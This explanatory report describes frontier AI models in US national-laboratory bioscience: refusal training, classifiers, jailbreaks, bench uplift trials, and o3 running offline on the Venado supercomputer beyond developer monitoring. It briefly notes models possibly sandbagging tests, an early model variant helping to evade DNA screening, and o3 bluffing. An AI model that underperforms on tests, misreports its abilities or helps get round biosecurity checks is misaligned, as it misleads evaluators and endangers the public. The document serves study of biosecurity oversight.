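# Frontier AI models for bioscience in national laboratories and government agencies

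## What government biologists need from AI models, and what public products withhold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known ones. Since 2024, US national laboratories and government agencies have tested these models and used them for biological research, biodefence and assessing the risks the models pose. Developers train their public chatbots to decline some questions about pathogens and toxins, but government biologists ask such questions as part of their jobs. Some of these biologists now use models that run on a laboratory's own supercomputer or in a cloud reserved for government, and some work at institutions that a developer has vetted and for which it has relaxed its biology restrictions.

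### The national laboratories and their biology

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. Several DOE offices oversee them, including the Office of Science and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and contractors operate most of them, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *DOE National Laboratories*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017) explains this arrangement, called "government-owned, contractor-operated". DOE has 16 of these contractor-operated centres, which may be run by a university, another nonprofit organisation or an industrial firm, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. The government itself runs the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

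Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the laboratories of the NNSA, the part of DOE that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and they also do a good deal of unclassified science. As of October 2020, Triad National Security ran Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security ran Lawrence Livermore, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia ran Sandia, according to a list from the laboratory directors' council (NLDC, 2021). Each operator is a limited liability company. An agreement to put an AI model into one of these laboratories therefore involves at least three parties: the department that owns the laboratory, the company that runs it and the developer of the model.

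The Department of Energy (DOE) came to biology through research on how radiation affects living things, and later helped to start the Human Genome Project. Its laboratories still sequence and study genomes, mostly those of microbes and plants, and their bioenergy researchers try to turn plant matter into fuels and chemicals. Their more sensitive work is biodefence, which involves detecting a biological threat, working out what it can do, and preparing medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how Livermore combines AI, supercomputer simulation and laboratory tests to design and assess these countermeasures. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, hopes that AI tools will help scientists to interpret complex data, pick stronger candidates and connect design and simulation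 with experimental results. Public-health agencies have related needs, such as early warning of outbreaks and better diagnostics.

Government biologists need models that can answer detailed questions about pathogens, because designing a treatment requires knowing how the pathogen causes harm. Often the models must also handle data that is not allowed to leave government systems. Ordinary chatbot accounts are poorly suited to both needs.

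### Why a harmless question can look dangerous

Dual-use biology is knowledge or work that can serve medicine and defence but can also be used to make weapons. For example, a technician who makes an animal vaccine from a weakened virus might ask a chatbot why her latest batch grew poorly. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus could have the same problem and might ask about it in nearly the same words. The model receives only the text of the question, with no independent information about where it came from.

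OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments among the skills that speed up research but could also help people with minimal expertise recreate a known threat. It adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results and safeguards, lists skill at troubleshooting real laboratory protocols as a benefit in one chapter and as a possible hazard in the next. For the hazard test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each, describing an error in carrying out the procedure and the failure that followed. A high score suggests the model could help a vaccine laboratory, but it is also evidence that the model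 could coach a beginner through work that used to require an experienced colleague.

Risk depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure uplift on a proxy task, a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for the US government, and developers also hire or invite private testers.

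### The safeguards of a public chatbot

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide how much protection a model needs, lists possible safeguards against malicious users in an appendix. The list is illustrative, and OpenAI does not promise to use every safeguard at every launch.

Public products withhold answers first through training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse high-risk requests. The refusal boundary is the line between the biology requests a model answers and those it declines, and the developer can move it without changing what the model knows. OpenAI wrote a set of questions on biological risk with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and its main public model of autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra, refused 29.2% of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6,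 which OpenAI supplies only to approved organisations, refused 9.4%, although it has the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The questions test obscure, hands-on knowledge from every stage of making a biological threat, so a public model would refuse far fewer queries in an ordinary genomics laboratory.

Refusal training can fail because users find jailbreaks, wordings that get round it. Developers therefore add classifiers, automated monitors that check the exchange and stop a dangerous answer while the model is producing it. Safeguards trained into the model's weights are called model-level, and those added around the model are called system-level. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of an OpenAI flagship model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the biological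 classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders). OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full public safeguards had refused throughout, so someone using the finished product would not have noticed that the model-level safeguards had failed.

Even together, the two layers leave gaps. SecureBio's BioTIER test uses benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the benign prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. On this evidence, a biologist with routine questions loses almost nothing by using a public chatbot. The difficulty is with dual-use questions, which are a large part of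 biodefence work.

Account monitoring is slower and looks at more than one exchange. Automated systems search for patterns across a customer's requests, human investigators look into the suspicious ones, and the developer may alert the police. As a last resort, the developer can ban a person or a whole organisation, and it can use identity checks to stop a banned user from opening a new account. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI claimed to monitor its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings. The exceptions matter for government deployments, because some of these run where the developer cannot see them.

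OpenAI's appendix also lists trust-based access, which gives vetted institutions capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. It moves the main check from the wording of the question to the identity of the person asking. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for example, OpenAI relied chiefly on vetting customers and did not use real-time blocking, but it still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help to make a biological weapon.

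### High and Critical capability

OpenAI uses two capability levels to decide how much of this protection a model needs. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures this help, or uplift, against a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

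A model meets the Critical level if it passes either of two tests. Under the first, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the class for agents that spread easily and kill many of those infected. Under the second, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

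Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misuse in place, and it must protect the model's weights against theft. For Critical capability, safeguards are also required during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee can review the decision and the full board can reverse it, but no government body has a vote.

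ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A High label therefore does not mean that tests have shown a model provides such help.

OpenAI first declared a model Critical in September 2026, for cybersecurity, while biology stayed at High (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). By then it was revising the whole policy, most of which dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November it still gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same ratings, High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi, who reads system cards closely, doubted that the model deserved a Critical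 rating in biology but was not confident that it did not, partly because he worried that models may recognise a test and underperform on it.

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also requires stronger safeguards at set capability thresholds. The two companies set and name their thresholds differently, so OpenAI's High rating has no exact Anthropic equivalent.

### Three ways to get a model, and who controls it

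A government body can most simply use a frontier model as any business does, with staff sending prompts (the text they type or upload) to the developer's ordinary cloud. A second option is a government cloud, which consists of data centres, or separate sections of them, that a provider reserves for public bodies. Agencies look there for FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation for the cloud services its agencies use. The operator may be a cloud company licensed to offer the model, or the developer itself with a separate government edition. An institution can also obtain the model's weights and run it on its own computers without the developer.

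The table shows what usually applies, which depends on where the model and its supporting systems run. A contract can change most of it.

| | Developer's ordinary cloud | Government cloud | Institution's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the prompts | The institution and the developer | The institution and, within the contract, the cloud's operator; a separate developer only by agreement | The institution; the developer only if the institution shares its records |
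| Who can change the safeguards | The developer | The developer for the model's training; the operator for the filters around it, within agreed limits | The institution has the technical means; its licence may forbid changes |
| Who can switch the model off | The developer, for one customer or for all | The operator; a separate developer by withdrawing its licence | The institution; the developer can end the licence but has no switch if the machine is offline |

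When the developer hosts the model in its own cloud, it keeps every layer described above. It can tighten a classifier overnight, and the customer may not find out until a prompt that worked the day before fails. It can also withdraw the model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI already has systems for taking down the models it serves to outside customers.

When a model runs in a government cloud, control over its safeguards is divided, and the division varies by product. The model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse, but monitoring may pass to an operator who knows cloud security well and has no biologists on staff to judge a suspicious prompt. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing possible misuse depends on how the customer deploys the model and what information reaches the company.

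Installing the model on the institution's own machines is the most extensive form of access. In 2025, OpenAI listed the release of weights among the access conditions that could vary with how much it trusts a customer. An installed model keeps its trained refusals, but it runs without classifiers and account monitoring unless someone installs them too. Without them, a gap like the one SecureBio found in the early GPT-6.2 Astra would be left open. A later correction would reach the laboratory only when someone delivered new weights. The institution keeps its prompts private and need not worry that a dispute with the supplier will stop its work during an outbreak. It must also guard the weights, which the NNSA laboratories are better equipped to do than most institutions because of their long experience protecting nuclear secrets.

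The leading example is OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that all three NNSA laboratories share. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the installation but does not disclose who could read the prompts, alter the safeguards or shut the models down.

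## 2024: testing GPT-4o at the laboratory bench in Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos began a biology experiment together before OpenAI's reasoning models went onto Venado. They announced it in July 2024 to test whether a chatbot could help people do laboratory work. OpenAI's earlier study had tested only what people could write down.

### The written study of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the people in each half to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4.

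Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and used a different agent and process in each, so that completing all five would not give anyone a usable plan. Expert graders, who did not know which answers had involved GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy measured whether the answer contained the key steps, and completeness whether it had the details needed to carry them out.

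Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. People with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The result is uncertain, partly because each of the four groups had about 25 people, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI was also comparing many scores at once, which called for a stricter test of each one. Had it looked only at total accuracy, the difference would have counted as significant. OpenAI questioned whether the usual tests suit this kind of work, because they guard against false alarms, and a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

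The experts gained more from AI than the students did, but the models' safeguards may explain as much of the gap as expertise does. The experts used a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and they worked at a guarded site where staff had taken away their phones. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About a tenth of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error.

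OpenAI was also surprised by how much dangerous material people could find without AI, including step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. It thought that a lack of laboratory access or practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back, and a written test measures neither. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that OpenAI might have overstated its result. He had the same doubt about a study by the research institute RAND that reported no increase in risk after testing only whether people could plan an attack.

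### What OpenAI and Los Alamos planned

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced an evaluation study with the Bioscience Division at Los Alamos. A 2023 executive order had given the DOE laboratories a role in evaluating frontier models. The study was to use GPT-4o, which accepted speech and images as well as text, and a real-time voice system that OpenAI had not yet released.

Experts with doctorates and novices would both carry out and troubleshoot a safe laboratory protocol. The protocol would consist of standard tasks chosen as proxies for more complex dual-use work. OpenAI gave three examples: transformation (putting foreign genetic material into an organism), cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying outside the body), and cell separation (for instance, in a centrifuge). The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved task completion and accuracy in both groups.

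OpenAI wanted to test bench work because knowing a procedure is different from being able to do it. In its example, someone may know that a sample needs mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and even write out the steps, but still fail with a real sample. Much of this skill is tacit, learned through practice and by watching colleagues. It includes recognizing healthy cells and moving a liquid without contaminating it. If a lack of tacit skill stops most novices, a model that can teach it removes a barrier, while one that only recites protocols adds little danger.

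Voice and vision mattered because a beginner who does not know what the equipment is called cannot easily describe a problem in writing. OpenAI suggested that, with GPT-4o, that person could point a camera at the bench and ask about the problem.

The two partners described the project differently. OpenAI wrote mostly about helping scientists, though it also promised safety evaluations. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) put the threat first and asked how such models could make it easier for non-experts to create a biological weapon, yet its description of the test mentions only experts. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), the first experiment would use AI to help someone unskilled in molecular biology engineer insulin-producing *E. coli*. Both the laboratory and Axios described the January finding as a "mild uplift", omitting the qualifier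 "at most" and the fact that the result was not statistically significant.

Nick Generous, a deputy group leader at Los Alamos, said the laboratory's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the work. In its own announcement, the laboratory called it the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG). The group's job was to study the benefits and risks of AI and promote the secure use of AI tools.

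### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers first decide what kind of person they are worried about, or hope to help, and what resources that person would have. They then choose a proxy task to match and randomly split volunteers into two groups. Both groups get the same instructions, equipment and time. One group may use the internet and the AI model, while the comparison group may use only the internet.

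The comparison group needs the internet because anyone without a chatbot would still have search engines, textbooks and videos. If the group had nothing, the measured benefit of the model would include everything its users could have looked up. The group must also have no access to AI, which is harder to arrange now that search engines show AI-written summaries above their results. If the trial is meant to represent someone working alone, neither group should have expert help.

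After running the Los Alamos experiment, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave advice on choosing a task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. First, no mistake that a beginner is likely to make should create a hazard. Second, the task should be so hard that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish it, because if that group already succeeds, the model has no room to improve on its results. They also recommend splitting the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which shows where the model helps. Where possible, they would measure success with instruments, because an observer's impression can be biased.

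A task can also be too hard. If hardly anyone finishes it with or without AI, researchers learn little about the model unless they recorded how far people got.

Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards tests the product the public can buy, while one without them comes closer to showing what the model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak or stolen the weights.

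### What happened at Los Alamos

The results came out in December 2025, 17 months after the announcement, and the experiment was much smaller than the one the partners had described. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience took part, five in each group, and there was no group of experts. The AI group typed questions to ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. The researchers encouraged the group to use its "deep research" mode.

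The team had tried voice and video first, but volunteers found them distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The model also gave wrong instructions for the equipment. It told people to press a nonexistent red button so often that the researchers called the fault the "red-button" problem. Switching to o1 with deep research seemed to fix this, though people then complained that long, overly detailed answers slowed them down. The paper reports nothing else about voice and vision, which had been central to the 2024 plan. Its success rates are for o1, so they are not evidence about GPT-4o.

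The task took three days. On the first day, participants put a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, into *E. coli* and spread the bacteria on plates containing an antibiotic that only bacteria with the plasmid could survive. On the second, they picked a colony, grew it to the right density and added a chemical that makes the bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. On the third, they grew the culture further and spun it down into a pellet, which the laboratory tested by mass spectrometry. Anyone who failed could try once more.

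| | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but with only ten people this is weak evidence that the model helped. If the model made no difference, random assignment would still put at least three of the four first-attempt successes in the AI group about one time in four. The AI group would also come out ahead on the other two measures half the time.

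The researchers also helped people who got stuck, for example by having an expert suggest how to word another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This help made the participants more like supervised trainees than people working alone, and it may be why most of the internet group eventually finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the task was too easy to show uplift well, and suggested making future tasks harder by limiting time or mislabelling samples. They called their work an underpowered pilot whose results were "consistent with" uplift.

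The team also argued that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. It preferred detailed records of how people use the model and where they go wrong. From such records at Los Alamos, the team identified laboratory equipment as an area where models mislead novices, and suggested that a model might refuse to give detailed instructions for operating it. Such refusals would also hurt students and new technicians, who need those instructions. But without enough participants, nobody can say whether a model raises the success rate, or whether its successor raises it more. The team's rule of thumb for the minimum size of the AI group is one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up on the AI after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people, and Los Alamos had five.

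Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research fund, and all four of the paper's authors worked there. OpenAI provided the models, and two of its staff gave technical help.

People cited the project long before it had results. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Nature*, opened with the Los Alamos tests and correctly described them as under way. OpenAI mentioned the work in 2025, also without results, when it explained how it was preparing for more capable models. In July 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory went further, stating in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". It also described the participants as learning to produce and purify insulin. In the experiment reported five months later, they produced proinsulin at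 most, and purifying it was not part of the task. The paper reporting that experiment is the better source to cite on uplift, and it supports a much weaker claim than the laboratory's July statement.

The study moved attention from test scores to what people manage to do. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, welcomes the study for this reason and complains that most discussion of AI in biology still treats uplift as a benchmark score.

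### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger bench trial in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

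The study used five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured a quantity of RNA. The team kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their only laboratory training was in safety.

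The team supplied the comparison group with computers that blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging. Participants in this group could read discussion forums but not post questions. In the exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them, so the assessors could not tell whose work they were judging.

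The other 77 people had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so real-time blocking cannot explain the results. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before random assignment.

The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three tasks in the middle of the sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this small difference.

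Results on the individual tasks hinted at a benefit. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who had attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also reached the goal for cell culture about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked across the four tasks after pipetting.

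So few people finished the central tasks that Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks and adjusted for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 people finished such a task with the internet alone, about 28 would finish with AI by the best estimate, but anything from 15 to 52 would fit the interval.

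Records of what participants did help explain the weak result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, the AI users lost some faith in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares high benchmark scores to memorising a driver's manual, which does not show that someone can drive.

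### "No effect found" and "an effect is possible"

The trial can reasonably be read as finding no effect. On the main question, which the team fixed in advance, AI made no detectable difference to whether people finished the central sequence. The signs of a benefit came from other measures. The team tested several tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely, and it designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

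The trial does not rule out a real effect. The team chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the sequence. With the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the pooled analysis, the probability that AI helps at least somewhat is 85.5%, and the AI group's steady lead on intermediate steps also suggests a benefit.

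The evidence fits a modest benefit for novices better than a large one. Based on the pooled estimate, an effect much larger than 2.5-fold is unlikely. But this applies to separate tasks in a stocked laboratory, where participants did not have to buy materials, set up the laboratory, or carry one project through from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

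Neither reading can be applied to the models of late 2026. When the trial began, its participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only on day 28, too late for most of the work. Wrong DNA sequences were among the main problems in 2025, and a model that gives fewer of them could help novices considerably more. Better text answers might help much less with sterile technique. People are also getting more practice with chatbots, so the same model might be more useful to next year's beginners. Only a new trial would show the combined effect of these changes.

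The results are even less informative about trained biologists, who are the people most likely to use these models at a national laboratory. The model might be more useful to experts because they can spot a wrong sequence and ask better follow-up questions, but they already know how to keep cells alive and need no help with the tasks on which novices gained most. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes GPT-5 improving a DNA-cloning protocol, but that experiment tested the model's ideas and did not compare biologists working with and without it. The 2024 plan for Los Alamos included such a comparison, but the published study included only novices.

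## 2025: OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that the three NNSA laboratories now share. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network with no connection to the internet. The laboratories could then use the model on data that must never reach a commercial cloud, but OpenAI probably lost most of its ability to see or control how they used the model.

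### From the agreement to the installation

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January at a meeting in Washington. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. OpenAI had not yet chosen a model. It promised "o1 or another o-series model", from its line of reasoning models, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025).

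OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft, its preferred supplier of computing power, on the deployment, but did not explain what Microsoft would do on a government-owned machine. The laboratory's announcements in January and August 2025 do not mention Microsoft.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado in Wisconsin and delivered it in March 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). It contains 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Another 920 superchips have only ordinary processors. Los Alamos already owned hardware that could run a frontier model because it had planned to use Venado for subjects such as materials science and astrophysics.

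The weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. OpenAI sent them in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. o3 is a successor to o1, which volunteers had used at the bench.

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August. If that is right, o3 may have run on a less restricted network for up to three months, while scientists were using the machine for many kinds of research. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, said this was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind.

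Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use the model from their desktop computers, much as they would a public chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. The laboratories have not published how many people use the model or how much of the machine it takes up.

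Neither OpenAI nor the laboratories have announced a model newer than o3 for Venado. In December 2025 OpenAI said only that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" there, and Keating's April 2026 article mentions only o3. The laboratories may have upgraded without telling the public. If they have not, their scientists are still using o3, which the novices in Active Site's trial used in the summer of 2025 and which is several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

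The move to the classified network also ended several research projects that had been running on Venado. According to Vox, this is one big reason Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. HPE will build both with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026). Vox expected them in the summer of 2026, but *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives 2027 for the full deployment of Mission and 2028 for Vision. Until then, Los Alamos biologists without a security clearance must look for a frontier model elsewhere. OpenAI has not publicly committed to putting a model on either machine.

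### How much of the work is biology

In January 2025, OpenAI listed six uses for its models, two of which involve biology. One is to find new ways of treating and preventing disease. The other is to detect natural and man-made threats, "such as biology and cyber", before they emerge. The other four are basic science, energy, fundamental physics, and cybersecurity together with protection of the power grid. OpenAI discussed nuclear security separately and at greater length.

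Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the same six uses in its own announcement that day, with disease first. It presented them as examples of what such partnerships could accomplish and named no project, team or budget.

By August, the stated plans no longer included treating disease. The laboratory mentioned it only as a field in which Venado had produced breakthroughs during its first year, and o3 was not on the machine for most of that year. The plans it listed were research on how plutonium ages, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" and other national security work. NNSA (2025) published almost the same text, including a statement from Teresa Robbins, its acting administrator. Her examples of how the agency was using AI were analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running its facilities, none of which is specific to biology.

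Los Alamos has not said what it meant by the phrase about guardrails. The phrase may refer to ordinary biodefence, such as detecting a pathogen or preparing a drug against it. But AI developers use "guardrails" for the safeguards on their models, and the laboratory has a group that studies whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. If that is the meaning, biologists would be using Venado to test AI safeguards. A classified machine would suit such tests well, because the questions and answers can themselves be dangerous.

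The staff who spoke to Vox talked mostly about weapons. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped AI could help design explosives that do not go off when dropped, and weapon parts that are cheaper and safer to make. Keating also met chemists who use AI to design radiation treatments for cancer, but he does not report that they use Venado or OpenAI's model.

OpenAI has said more about biology elsewhere in the DOE laboratories. About 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying out its reasoning models, including o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI said the topics included identifying bacteria for use in medicine and as natural pesticides. No comparable detail is public for Venado. Secrecy could explain this, and scientists there may be using o3 for biology. But while biology is an announced use of the models on Venado, no public project or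 result shows that it has become a regular one.

A closed network also makes the model less useful for some biology. Unlike the model in the bench study, o3 on Venado cannot search the web, so it can use new papers and public genome databases only if staff have copied them onto the network. To ask about a new outbreak strain, a scientist would first have to bring in the genetic sequence and relevant papers, and would normally need a security review before taking the answer out. These limits follow from the design of a closed network, and the laboratories have not described how they deal with them.

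### What OpenAI can still see and control

OpenAI and the laboratories have published very little about the safeguards on Venado. The table separates documented facts from inferences drawn from the network being closed.

| | What is documented | What the design suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, according to Vox | OpenAI sees prompts only if the laboratory shows them to staff with clearances |
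| Blocking answers | Nothing | Real-time blocking works only if someone installed a classifier on Venado, and the laboratory would receive its alerts |
| Updating the model | OpenAI delivered the weights physically | Each new version needs another delivery and the laboratory's cooperation |
| Revoking access | Nothing | OpenAI can end the licence and withhold new versions, but cannot switch off the installed copy from outside |
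| Protecting the weights | Armed guards on the journey, a classified network afterwards | The laboratory guards the weights, and OpenAI relies on it to report a theft |
| Logging use | Nothing | Los Alamos, as the operator, holds whatever logs exist |

Anthropic has described a similar loss of control on the Pentagon's systems. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that it could not see how the Pentagon used its models once they were deployed, had no technical means of controlling them and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and showing that it could not interfere helped its case. Its claim also concerns different machines and a different developer, but if OpenAI has no connection to Venado, it faces the same technical obstacle.

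OpenAI prefers to host its models itself. In February 2026 it agreed to supply them to the Pentagon for classified work, but only through the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), cloud hosting lets the company run and update its own classifiers and "independently verify" that the Pentagon keeps to the agreed limits. On a machine that the laboratory runs, OpenAI would have to rely on the laboratory to do both.

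In the same document, OpenAI claimed that the Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI. Taken literally, that includes its own arrangement at Los Alamos. OpenAI also wrote that it had at first stayed out of classified contracts because its safeguards were not ready, although o3 had by then been on a classified network for about six months. It presumably meant military contracts. The limits in the Pentagon agreement concern domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, which are smaller concerns on a laboratory supercomputer. Biological misuse is a separate danger, and the ability to run and update classifiers would help against it at both the Pentagon and the laboratory.

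How much the missing controls matter depends on who might misuse the model. The public safeguards have to prevent misuse by anonymous users, who cannot access Venado. Venado's users have passed background checks, and their employers know who they are. This screening excludes most of the people OpenAI worries about. The remaining risk is the rare employee who turns to harmful work and already has training, equipment and perhaps access to pathogens.

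The warning sign would more likely be a pattern in such a person's prompts over weeks than any single question, and only someone with the logs could see it. Classified systems normally record what their users do, so Los Alamos probably has these logs. But the security officers who read them are usually looking for leaked secrets, and may not notice that a series of questions about a virus has moved from treating it to making it more dangerous. Different contractors run the three laboratories that share the machine, so a Livermore scientist's prompts could sit in a log that Livermore does not control. The laboratories have not said who would review the logs.

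Honest mistakes are probably the more common problem. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* drew attention to the Vox article on an internet forum, where one reader worried about o3's "catastrophic willingness to bluff about almost anything" and hoped that the laboratories had used it only for work they could check. That is one person's opinion, but the invented red button at Los Alamos and the wrong DNA sequences in Active Site's trial give some reason to share the concern. Experienced biologists will catch more of these errors than novices did, but OpenAI will not learn of errors caught on Venado unless someone is allowed to report them and does so.

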